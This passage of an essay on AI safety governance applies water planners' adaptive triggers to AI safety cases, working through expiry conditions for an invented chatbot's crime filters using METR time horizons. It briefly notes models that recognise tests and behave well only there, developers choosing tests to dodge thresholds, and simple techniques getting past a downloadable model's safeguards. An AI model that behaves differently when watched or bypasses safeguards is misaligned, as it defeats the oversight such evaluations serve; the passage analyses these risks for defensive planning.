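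Mengesha concedes that the registry would be costly and could fail. Someone would have to map the scenarios, find credible signposts and keep collecting data for years. If the money ran out, live monitoring would be reduced to occasional check-ins. False alarms would damage the registry's credibility, and missed warnings would let harm build up. Companies prefer to keep their plans vague because this helps them bargain with regulators and rivals. The burden falls on those who slow down or keep staff on standby, while everybody shares the benefits, so each organisation has a reason to let others go first.

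The plans might be of little use. Companies could file responses they can't or don't intend to carry out, and others might mistake these for real preparation. Companies could also press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. Mengesha replies that an imperfect registry soon is better than a perfect one later, and that a basic version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. A trial like that would be cheap and might well reveal gaps. But without bonds, it would rely on goodwill at exactly the point where the threshold game breaks down.

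Governments can also deal with disagreement about thresholds by preparing measures that would be useful wherever the threshold lies. In their later paper, Mengesha and colleagues rated what governments would need to be able to do in a range of AI emergencies, from engineered viruses to a loss of control over AI. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried, so a government could start on these before it had agreed how much risk to accept. This was a pilot study, in which the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice. They also acknowledge that their method shows what a government should have ready but not when to invest in the more expensive items, so somebody would still have to set a trigger for those investments.

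### When abilities jump

The sea rises by millimetres a year, but a developer can release a far more capable model in a day. Kolt and colleagues compare the sudden appearance of new abilities in AI models to water freezing at a certain temperature. If abilities appear this suddenly, a trigger based on the recent trend may fire too late or not at all.

Hacking provides the clearest recent evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The estimate is based on about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. If a plan had counted on nine months to prepare for that level of ability, about two would have been left, or none at the upper end of the interval. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*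 reports another very large leap with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The trend can also change. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that the UK government now thinks AI hacking ability doubles every four months, rather than every eight, as it previously estimated. At the new rate, a margin meant to cover eight months of progress would have to be a factor of four instead of two.

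The best reply is that a jump in capability changes when a plan's condition is met, but not the condition itself. A developer who tests a model before release can discover the jump and hold the model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Testing before release does not help with a model already on the market, whose safety case could fail the day another company releases a model much better at hacking.

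Even then there may be some warning, because the most capable models have so far appeared first behind access controls. Epoch AI reports an estimate that GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, had hacking abilities between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came out four to seven months earlier. A jump in a restricted model's abilities is therefore a signpost for what attackers may be able to download some months later. This is a single estimate, and the delay could shrink, but the signpost gives developers something to monitor outside their own company.

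Kolt and colleagues recommend acting on partial evidence, because the harm from delay can multiply while the burden of early action grows steadily. In another invented example, a flaw in an AI service causes €1 million of damage in its first week and the damage doubles each week, while suspending the service costs €5 million a week. After two weeks, the damage totals €3 million and a suspension would have cost €10 million. After six weeks, the damage totals €63 million, against €30 million for the suspension. The argument is strong for harms that spread this way, such as a virus or a failure that passes between systems. If the damage stayed at €1 million a week, the suspension would always cost more than the damage it prevented.

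Water planners face a milder version of this objection if Antarctic ice loss speeds up. Even a steady rise in sea level can have sudden effects, as at the Maeslant barrier. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, similarly points out that AI test scores can follow a straight trend while practical impact makes a huge jump. But the Dutch would probably have years to respond to faster sea-level rise, while AI developers may have only weeks.

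### When a test runs out of room

An AI test may be useful for only a year, whereas a tide gauge can serve for a century. In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them, according to the technology news site QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

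A test near its ceiling can't show further progress. Tier 4 now has about 43 problems, so the difference between 96% and 98% is less than one problem. The same thing has happened with tests of hacking, a more dangerous ability than mathematics. Several of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were almost saturated, so the two models looked similar. Epoch AI found a gap between them only once harder tests were available. The comparison was also confused because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger.

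The test used to set a trigger may also contain errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. The scores of 5% and 97.6% therefore come from different versions of the test. This doesn't cast doubt on the large improvement, but a developer who had set a trigger at, say, 60% would have had to work out what that score meant on the corrected test.

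Evaluators can reply that they keep building harder tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, began in 2023 by asking chatbots questions about hacking. It then had models try to break into prepared systems, and later carry out simulated attacks with many steps. This has worked so far, but each new test may quickly become too easy as well. ExploitBench, one of the newer tests that showed Mythos Preview's lead, was saturated by September, when OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39% on a test rebuilt without historical software flaws, so that test can still measure some improvement.

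A developer could treat the test itself as a measure with a tipping point. For example, it might have a harder test ready before any model scores above 70%, and run the same models on both tests to convert the old trigger into a new value. The trigger should also be well below the test's ceiling. Water planners seldom need to replace a gauge for this reason, but they have a related problem when a government changes the standard, as the Dutch did in 2017.

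### When people and models react

People may change their behaviour once a measurement has consequences, whereas measuring the sea doesn't affect how fast it rises. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which compares climate and AI, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. It also warns of "reactive" risks, which arise when a technology or the people who run it respond to a rule, for instance by getting around it or provoking a backlash against it. If expensive safeguards were required at scores of 50% or more, a developer would have a reason to prefer a test on which its model scored 48%. Some models also show signs of identifying a situation as a possible test, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in ordinary use.

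The choice of test conditions alone can decide whether a trigger fires. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that the model scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software that evaluators use for every company's models. OpenAI gives a score of 99.9% with a custom adapter. Both figures can be correct. The standard software allows a fair comparison between models, while the adapter shows what the model can do with help designed for it. For a dangerous ability, the score with the adapter is more relevant, because attackers can build adapters too. But a company might prefer to use the higher score in its advertising and the lower one in its safety case, unless the trigger specifies which software to use.

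One defence is to keep part of the test secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of them from the withheld set. That is 25% of the withheld problems and about 11% of the ones OpenAI had access to. The numbers are small, but they show no sign that OpenAI's access inflated the score.

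This objection also applies to much of water planning. People build behind stronger dikes, users upstream take more water in dry years, and politicians may soften a target once it becomes expensive. But planners can still check sea level or rainfall, which nobody can adjust to avoid a trigger. AI developers have fewer signposts of this kind. The hacking tools that other people publish come closest, since a developer has much less influence over them than over its own tests.

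*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* also concludes that regulators should prepare to cope with some harm as well as try to prevent it. If attackers learn to stay just below a trigger, hospitals with good backups will suffer less than those without them.

### When the company that pays also measures

An AI developer often chooses its own threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and pays for the response. This probably influences the outcome at least sometimes. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) add in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that outsiders often can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold, because companies rely on private tests. Companies also define their thresholds differently. For hacking, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm to expect, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model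 could cross one and not the other. If one company adopts a weaker or vaguer threshold, its rivals come under pressure to do the same.

The paper proposes a common minimum threshold, with a shared procedure for measuring it. Companies could still set stricter ones. For each type of attack, the expected harm is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from a successful one. The threshold would apply to the difference between this figure with the model and without it. In an invented case, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs €500,000, for a total of €100 million. With the model's help they make 15,000 attempts and 3% succeed, which costs €225 million. The model has added €125 million. If restricting it to approved users would cut the added harm to a fifth, or €25 million, the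 same model could be above a €50 million threshold when anyone can use it and below it when access is restricted.

Unlike most company thresholds, this one can also be crossed because of changes outside the model. If someone publishes a free program that makes attacks with the model more likely to succeed, P rises and the model may cross the threshold even though its developer has changed nothing. A safety case that used the formula would therefore have a built-in expiry condition.

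The weak point of adaptive plans is the numbers they rely on. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values for hacking as illustrative, and found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons. Even the current cost of cybercrime is contested. One estimate puts it at about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. These figures measure different things, but a company free to choose between them could change its estimate of expected harm by a factor of 30. Someone outside the company would have to set the inputs, and no organization yet has the power to audit or enforce a common threshold.

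Giving the decision to a government removes one conflict of interest but can create others. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) lists regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over their regulators, among the risks of adaptive rules. Water planning also has conflicts, such as between the ministry that pays for a dike and the people who live behind it. But Dutch law sets the flood standards, and anyone who doubts a tide gauge's readings can compare them with those from neighbouring stations.

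Outside review is the most practical response for now, and it can be done with modest effort. The six people who examined DeepMind's safety case each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Working mainly from public documents, they found a serious weakness in the claim that a model could cause severe harm only if it were as good as the best humans at avoiding detection. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. Yet the reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model, and only the developer or a regulator can ensure that such findings are acted on.

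## Setting an expiry condition for one AI safety argument

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommended asking how long such a case should hold. A developer can use the planners' method to answer this for a single premise if somebody can measure the premise and estimate how fast it is changing. In the following example, the developer, the safety case and its limits are invented, but the growth rates come from published measurements.

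A developer offers a chatbot through its own website, with filters that block requests for help with serious crimes. In tests, red-teamers got past the filters reliably only after writing software to search for weaknesses, which took a skilled programmer more than 16 hours. The safety case is that the filters are adequate because few attackers have that skill. This argument assumes that the longest software tasks that free, downloadable AI tools complete half the time would take a skilled person at most 16 hours. If free tools can do longer tasks, an attacker no longer needs the programmer.

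| Part of the plan | Invented case |
|---|---|
| Objective | Unskilled attackers get past the filters in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts |
| Tipping point | Free tools complete tasks longer than 16 hours half the time |
| Signpost | The task length that the best downloadable model completes half the time |
| Owner | The head of safeguards, using an outside evaluator's readings |
| Response | Stronger filters, which take six months to build and test |

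The head of safeguards has to start the response when the signpost reaches its trigger, unless the board publishes a reason not to.

### What a 16-hour task measures

The signpost is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators time skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results. Task length is the time people need, which serves as a measure of difficulty. The model usually works several times faster.

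An attacker can retry a task that the model completes only half the time. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of four attempts would succeed 94% of the time. Real models are less random than this. On tasks near the limit of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third, so a persistent attacker could complete about two thirds of such tasks. The developer should allow for this when it chooses the 16 hours.

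METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier work. Searching for a way past a filter resembles METR's tasks more than most jobs do, because the attacker can see immediately whether the filter blocked a request.

### Working back from the limit

Let H be the tipping point, L the lead time, D the detection delay and d the doubling time. The detection delay runs from the moment free tools reach a level to the moment the developer has a reliable reading of it. If the tools are at level T when the detection delay starts, they will have grown by a factor of 2^((L + D)/d) by the time the response is ready. The response is just in time if

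T × 2^((L + D)/d) = H

so the trigger is

T = H × 2^(−(L + D)/d)

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the time horizons of public models are doubling about every 3.6 months. With a lead time of 6 months and a detection delay of 3, the tools have time for 9 / 3.6 = 2.5 doublings, and

T = 16 × 2^(−2.5) ≈ 2.8 hours

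The developer has to start when the reading for free tools is only 18% of the limit. That reading arrives three months late, when the tools can already do tasks that take about 5 hours, and six months later they reach the 16-hour limit.

With METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months, the trigger would be about 6.6 hours. The calculation adds the lead time to the detection delay, so cutting a month from measurement has the same effect on the trigger as cutting a month from building filters.

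The calculation for a dike is a subtraction. Suppose that a dike's tipping point is 50 centimetres above today's sea level, and that detection and construction take 25 years together (also invented). If the sea rises by r centimetres a year, the trigger is

T = 50 − 25 × r

The trigger is 40 centimetres (80% of the limit) at 4 millimetres a year and 25 centimetres (50%) at 10 millimetres a year.

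A trigger at 18% of the limit is harder to defend in a meeting than one at 80%. An official who hears that the sea has risen 40 of the permitted 50 centimetres can see that the limit is close. A manager who hears "2.8 hours out of 16" may conclude that there is plenty of room, even though more than half of the 16 hours is added in the last four months before the limit is reached.

Underestimating the rate of change leaves less time to respond in both cases. A planner who expects 4 millimetres a year and gets 10 has ten years after the trigger instead of 25. A developer who expects a doubling time of seven months and gets 3.6 has 4.6 months instead of nine. The planner loses a larger share of the time but can still do a lot in ten years.

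### Where downloadable models stand

METR's rate of 3.6 months is for public models in general, many of which are available only through a company's service, so applying it to downloadable models is an assumption. There are few direct measurements of downloadable models. The last downloadable model in a list of METR's updates through May 2026 is Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. A reader's comment on the forum post *how far behind are open models* gives Kimi K2's time horizon as 58 minutes under METR's older method.

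By December 2026, thirteen months later, that figure would reach about 12 hours if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, but only 3.5 hours if it doubled every seven months. At the slower rate, the horizon of free tools would still be below the 6.6-hour trigger.

Another estimate of the level comes from how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, the strongest downloadable model for hacking, scores about as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was available by September 2026, so the comparison is with closed models of February or March. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

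This estimate assumes that a lag in hacking is also a lag in general software work. METR's results offer some support for this, since DeepSeek's mid-2025 models performed similarly to the best models of late 2024 on METR's own software tasks. The lag also seems to be shrinking. The UK's AISI measured a hacking gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, and four to seven months for the more recent GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Downloadable models can only catch up if they improve faster than closed ones, so METR's rate may underestimate how fast they improve.

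Growth could still slow. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated the pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's figure for November 2026 shows no slowdown so far.

The hypothetical developer has therefore probably missed its trigger. Even the low end of the range for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is well above 2.8 hours. If free tools were at 12 hours in September and kept doubling every 3.6 months, they passed 16 hours about six weeks later. A developer that approved this safety case in December 2026 would be relying on a premise that may already be false.

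### When the reading is above the trigger

A developer in this position can act immediately, as Raso and colleagues suggest doing when monitoring can't give a timely signal. The readings can still help the developer decide when to take later measures.

The alternative is to shorten the lead time. Suppose the latest reading is 6 hours, which is lower than the published evidence suggests. Tools at that level reach 16 hours in 5.1 months, but the reading is already three months old, so only about two months are left. Filters that take six months would be four months late. If the developer had built and tested them in advance and kept them switched off, turning them on might take one month. The trigger would then be

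16 × 2^(−4/3.6) ≈ 7.4 hours

and a reading of 6 hours would leave a little time.

Strict filters block some legitimate questions, such as those from nurses and security staff, so there is a reason to prepare the filters but delay using them. Even with preparation, the trigger rises only to 12 hours if the lead time is two weeks and the detection delay is one month, and free tools were probably at that level in September.

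The developer could also move the tipping point, say from 16 hours to 40. That is legitimate if red-teamers repeat their tests and find that getting past the filters now takes longer. Without new tests, the developer is just moving the tipping point to suit the measurement.

### Three measures and their limits

The developer needs a plan for what follows the stronger filters. One possible pathway, with invented figures, has three steps:

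1. Stronger filters take six months to build. They stop being enough when free tools complete tasks longer than 64 hours half the time.
2. Restricting the chatbot to vetted users takes two months, mostly for identity checks and contracts. This stops being enough when the developer finds more than two vetted accounts in attackers' hands in one quarter.
3. Withdrawing the chatbot takes a day. This works as long as nobody outside the company has a copy of the weights.

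Going from 16 to 64 hours takes two doublings, so the stronger filters last 7.2 months. Preparing the vetted service needs five months, including three for detection, which puts its trigger at

64 × 2^(−5/3.6) ≈ 24 hours

The developer reaches this trigger about two months after switching on the new filters. If the filters were good for only 32 hours, the trigger would be about 12 hours, and the developer would have to start work on vetting before the filters were running. The Dutch have the same problem with barriers that wear out faster than engineers can replace them.

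The signpost to monitor also changes along the pathway. Once strangers can't use the chatbot, free tools matter less, because the remaining danger comes from people who deceive the vetting staff or steal an account. A developer that kept monitoring only task lengths would miss that danger.

Vetting users can preserve much of a model's benefit. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that the selected organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In the same paper, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's maker, but if these bypass rates are roughly right, attackers have reason to deceive vetting staff only for help that GLM-5.3 can't give.

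### Withdrawing a hosted model and recalling weights

The last step is quick only because the chatbot is a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls. Users don't have a copy of the model, so the developer can close accounts, change the filters or switch off the service for every user at once.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how this control ends. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the model's developer, Moonshot AI, unveiled it on 17 July and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it was short of computing power. Moonshot could turn people away while it was the only host. But it planned to release the weights by 27 July, after which other organisations could host and modify the model. Moonshot can close its own service after such a release, but it can't delete other people's copies or make those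 people install a new filter.

Released weights can't be withdrawn, so the lead time for withdrawal is in effect infinite and the formula gives a trigger of zero, which means that no reading would give enough warning. The decision node is the day of release, and the safety case has to hold for as long as people will use the copies.

Suppose people use them for three years. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024. For the premise to hold throughout, free tools on the day of release could complete tasks of at most

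16 hours / 1,024 ≈ 56 seconds

Free tools are far beyond that. A developer that wants to release weights therefore can't rely on this premise, and would need to argue that the model can't cause serious harm even without filters. It could also host the model for a year before releasing the weights, which would at least give it time to find some of its mistakes while it can still correct them.

### A noisy signpost

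The formula leaves out the uncertainty in time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the trigger between about 2.3 and 3.3 hours. The horizons themselves were much less certain. They would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another.

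Time horizons take more than four months to grow by a factor of 2.3. But a systematic error of that size does little damage if it affects the tipping point and the signpost equally. If red-teamers found the 16-hour limit by testing the filters with models whose horizons METR had measured, both numbers would be too high or too low by the same factor, and the trigger would still fire on time. The error matters when the limit comes from another source, such as the programmer's timesheet in the invented case. To be safe, that developer would divide its trigger by 2.3, which gives 1.2 hours.

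Different tests can also give different results for the same model. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses machine-learning tasks, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's estimate. It uses a language model to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need without AI help, while METR mostly timed real people and let them use AI on some tasks. A second test is useful for checking whether growth has sped up, but the developer can't compare its results with a limit set on METR's scale.

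Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for a model, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly regularly with task length, so the invented case is not much affected. A safety case with a 20-minute limit would be affected more, because a small improvement could take a model from 2 minutes to 30.

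### A sudden jump

Suppose the best free tool manages 2.5 hours, just below the trigger, and somebody then publishes one that manages 10 hours. Free tools would then reach 16 hours in only 2.4 months. If detection takes three months, the developer learns of the jump after its safety case has failed.

A jump of this kind is plausible, although a fourfold one would be large. Cotra reports that the longest measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months. At METR's current rate it would have grown by a factor of 1.6 in that time, but it grew by a factor of 2.4, which made it about 1.5 times as long as expected. Some of the difference may be noise. To allow for a jump of that size, a developer would divide the trigger by 1.5, which gives 1.9 hours.

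Tests that a model either passes or fails give even less warning. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a well-defended network, which the institute ran with the models' hacking safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. A trigger set at a 50% success rate would have given no signal until a single new release far exceeded it. A signpost should record partial progress, such as how many stages of an attack a model completes.

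Closed models are an earlier signpost, but their lead of four to seven months is too short for filters that take six months to build, unless the developer has prepared them in advance. That signpost has also already been triggered, since Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

### Two premises that fail together

A safety case usually rests on several premises, and one event can weaken more than one of them. Suppose the invented case also assumes that companies' software fixes reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws, so an attacker who gets past the filters still finds few easy targets. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The same downloadable model bears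 on both premises.

If each premise has a 10% chance of failing in a year and the failures are independent, both fail in the same year with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

If a single release would cause both failures, the probability is 10%. A developer that multiplied the two figures would underestimate the danger tenfold.

The premises can also fail jointly before either reaches its own limit. Attackers with 10-hour tools might do little harm if fixes arrive promptly but a lot if they arrive late. As with the combined tipping points on the Waas, the developer could set a lower limit for the combination, such as 8 hours once attackers can exploit fixes before users install them. The trigger is a fixed share of the limit, so it would fall from 2.8 to 1.4 hours. The simplest precaution is to list what could make each premise fail and, when one does, recheck every premise that shares a cause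 with it.

### When a calendar review has to back up the trigger

A trigger works only if somebody takes the measurements. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, may publish much later, and does not promise to cover every release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was much faster, appearing on 23 July, six days after Moonshot unveiled the model and four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. But a developer can't count on a government to test every model that quickly, so it should treat a missing measurement as a warning. In the invented case, the trigger could count as fired if nobody has measured the strongest downloadable models for three months.

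The detection delay includes the time between checks. The three months in the example could be two months between checks plus one month for testing. If the developer checked only every six months, the delay would be seven months and the trigger would drop to 1.3 hours.

A review is also necessary whenever the test changes. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable on that version, so the test could not have shown clearly how far a tool had exceeded the limit. The invented developer would have to convert both its limit and its trigger to the newer tasks.

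Even with perfectly accurate readings, the trigger would go out of date if the doubling time changed. Reviewers should recalculate it on a schedule, using the latest growth rate, lead time and detection delay. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 3, nine months would allow three doublings, so the trigger would be 2 hours.
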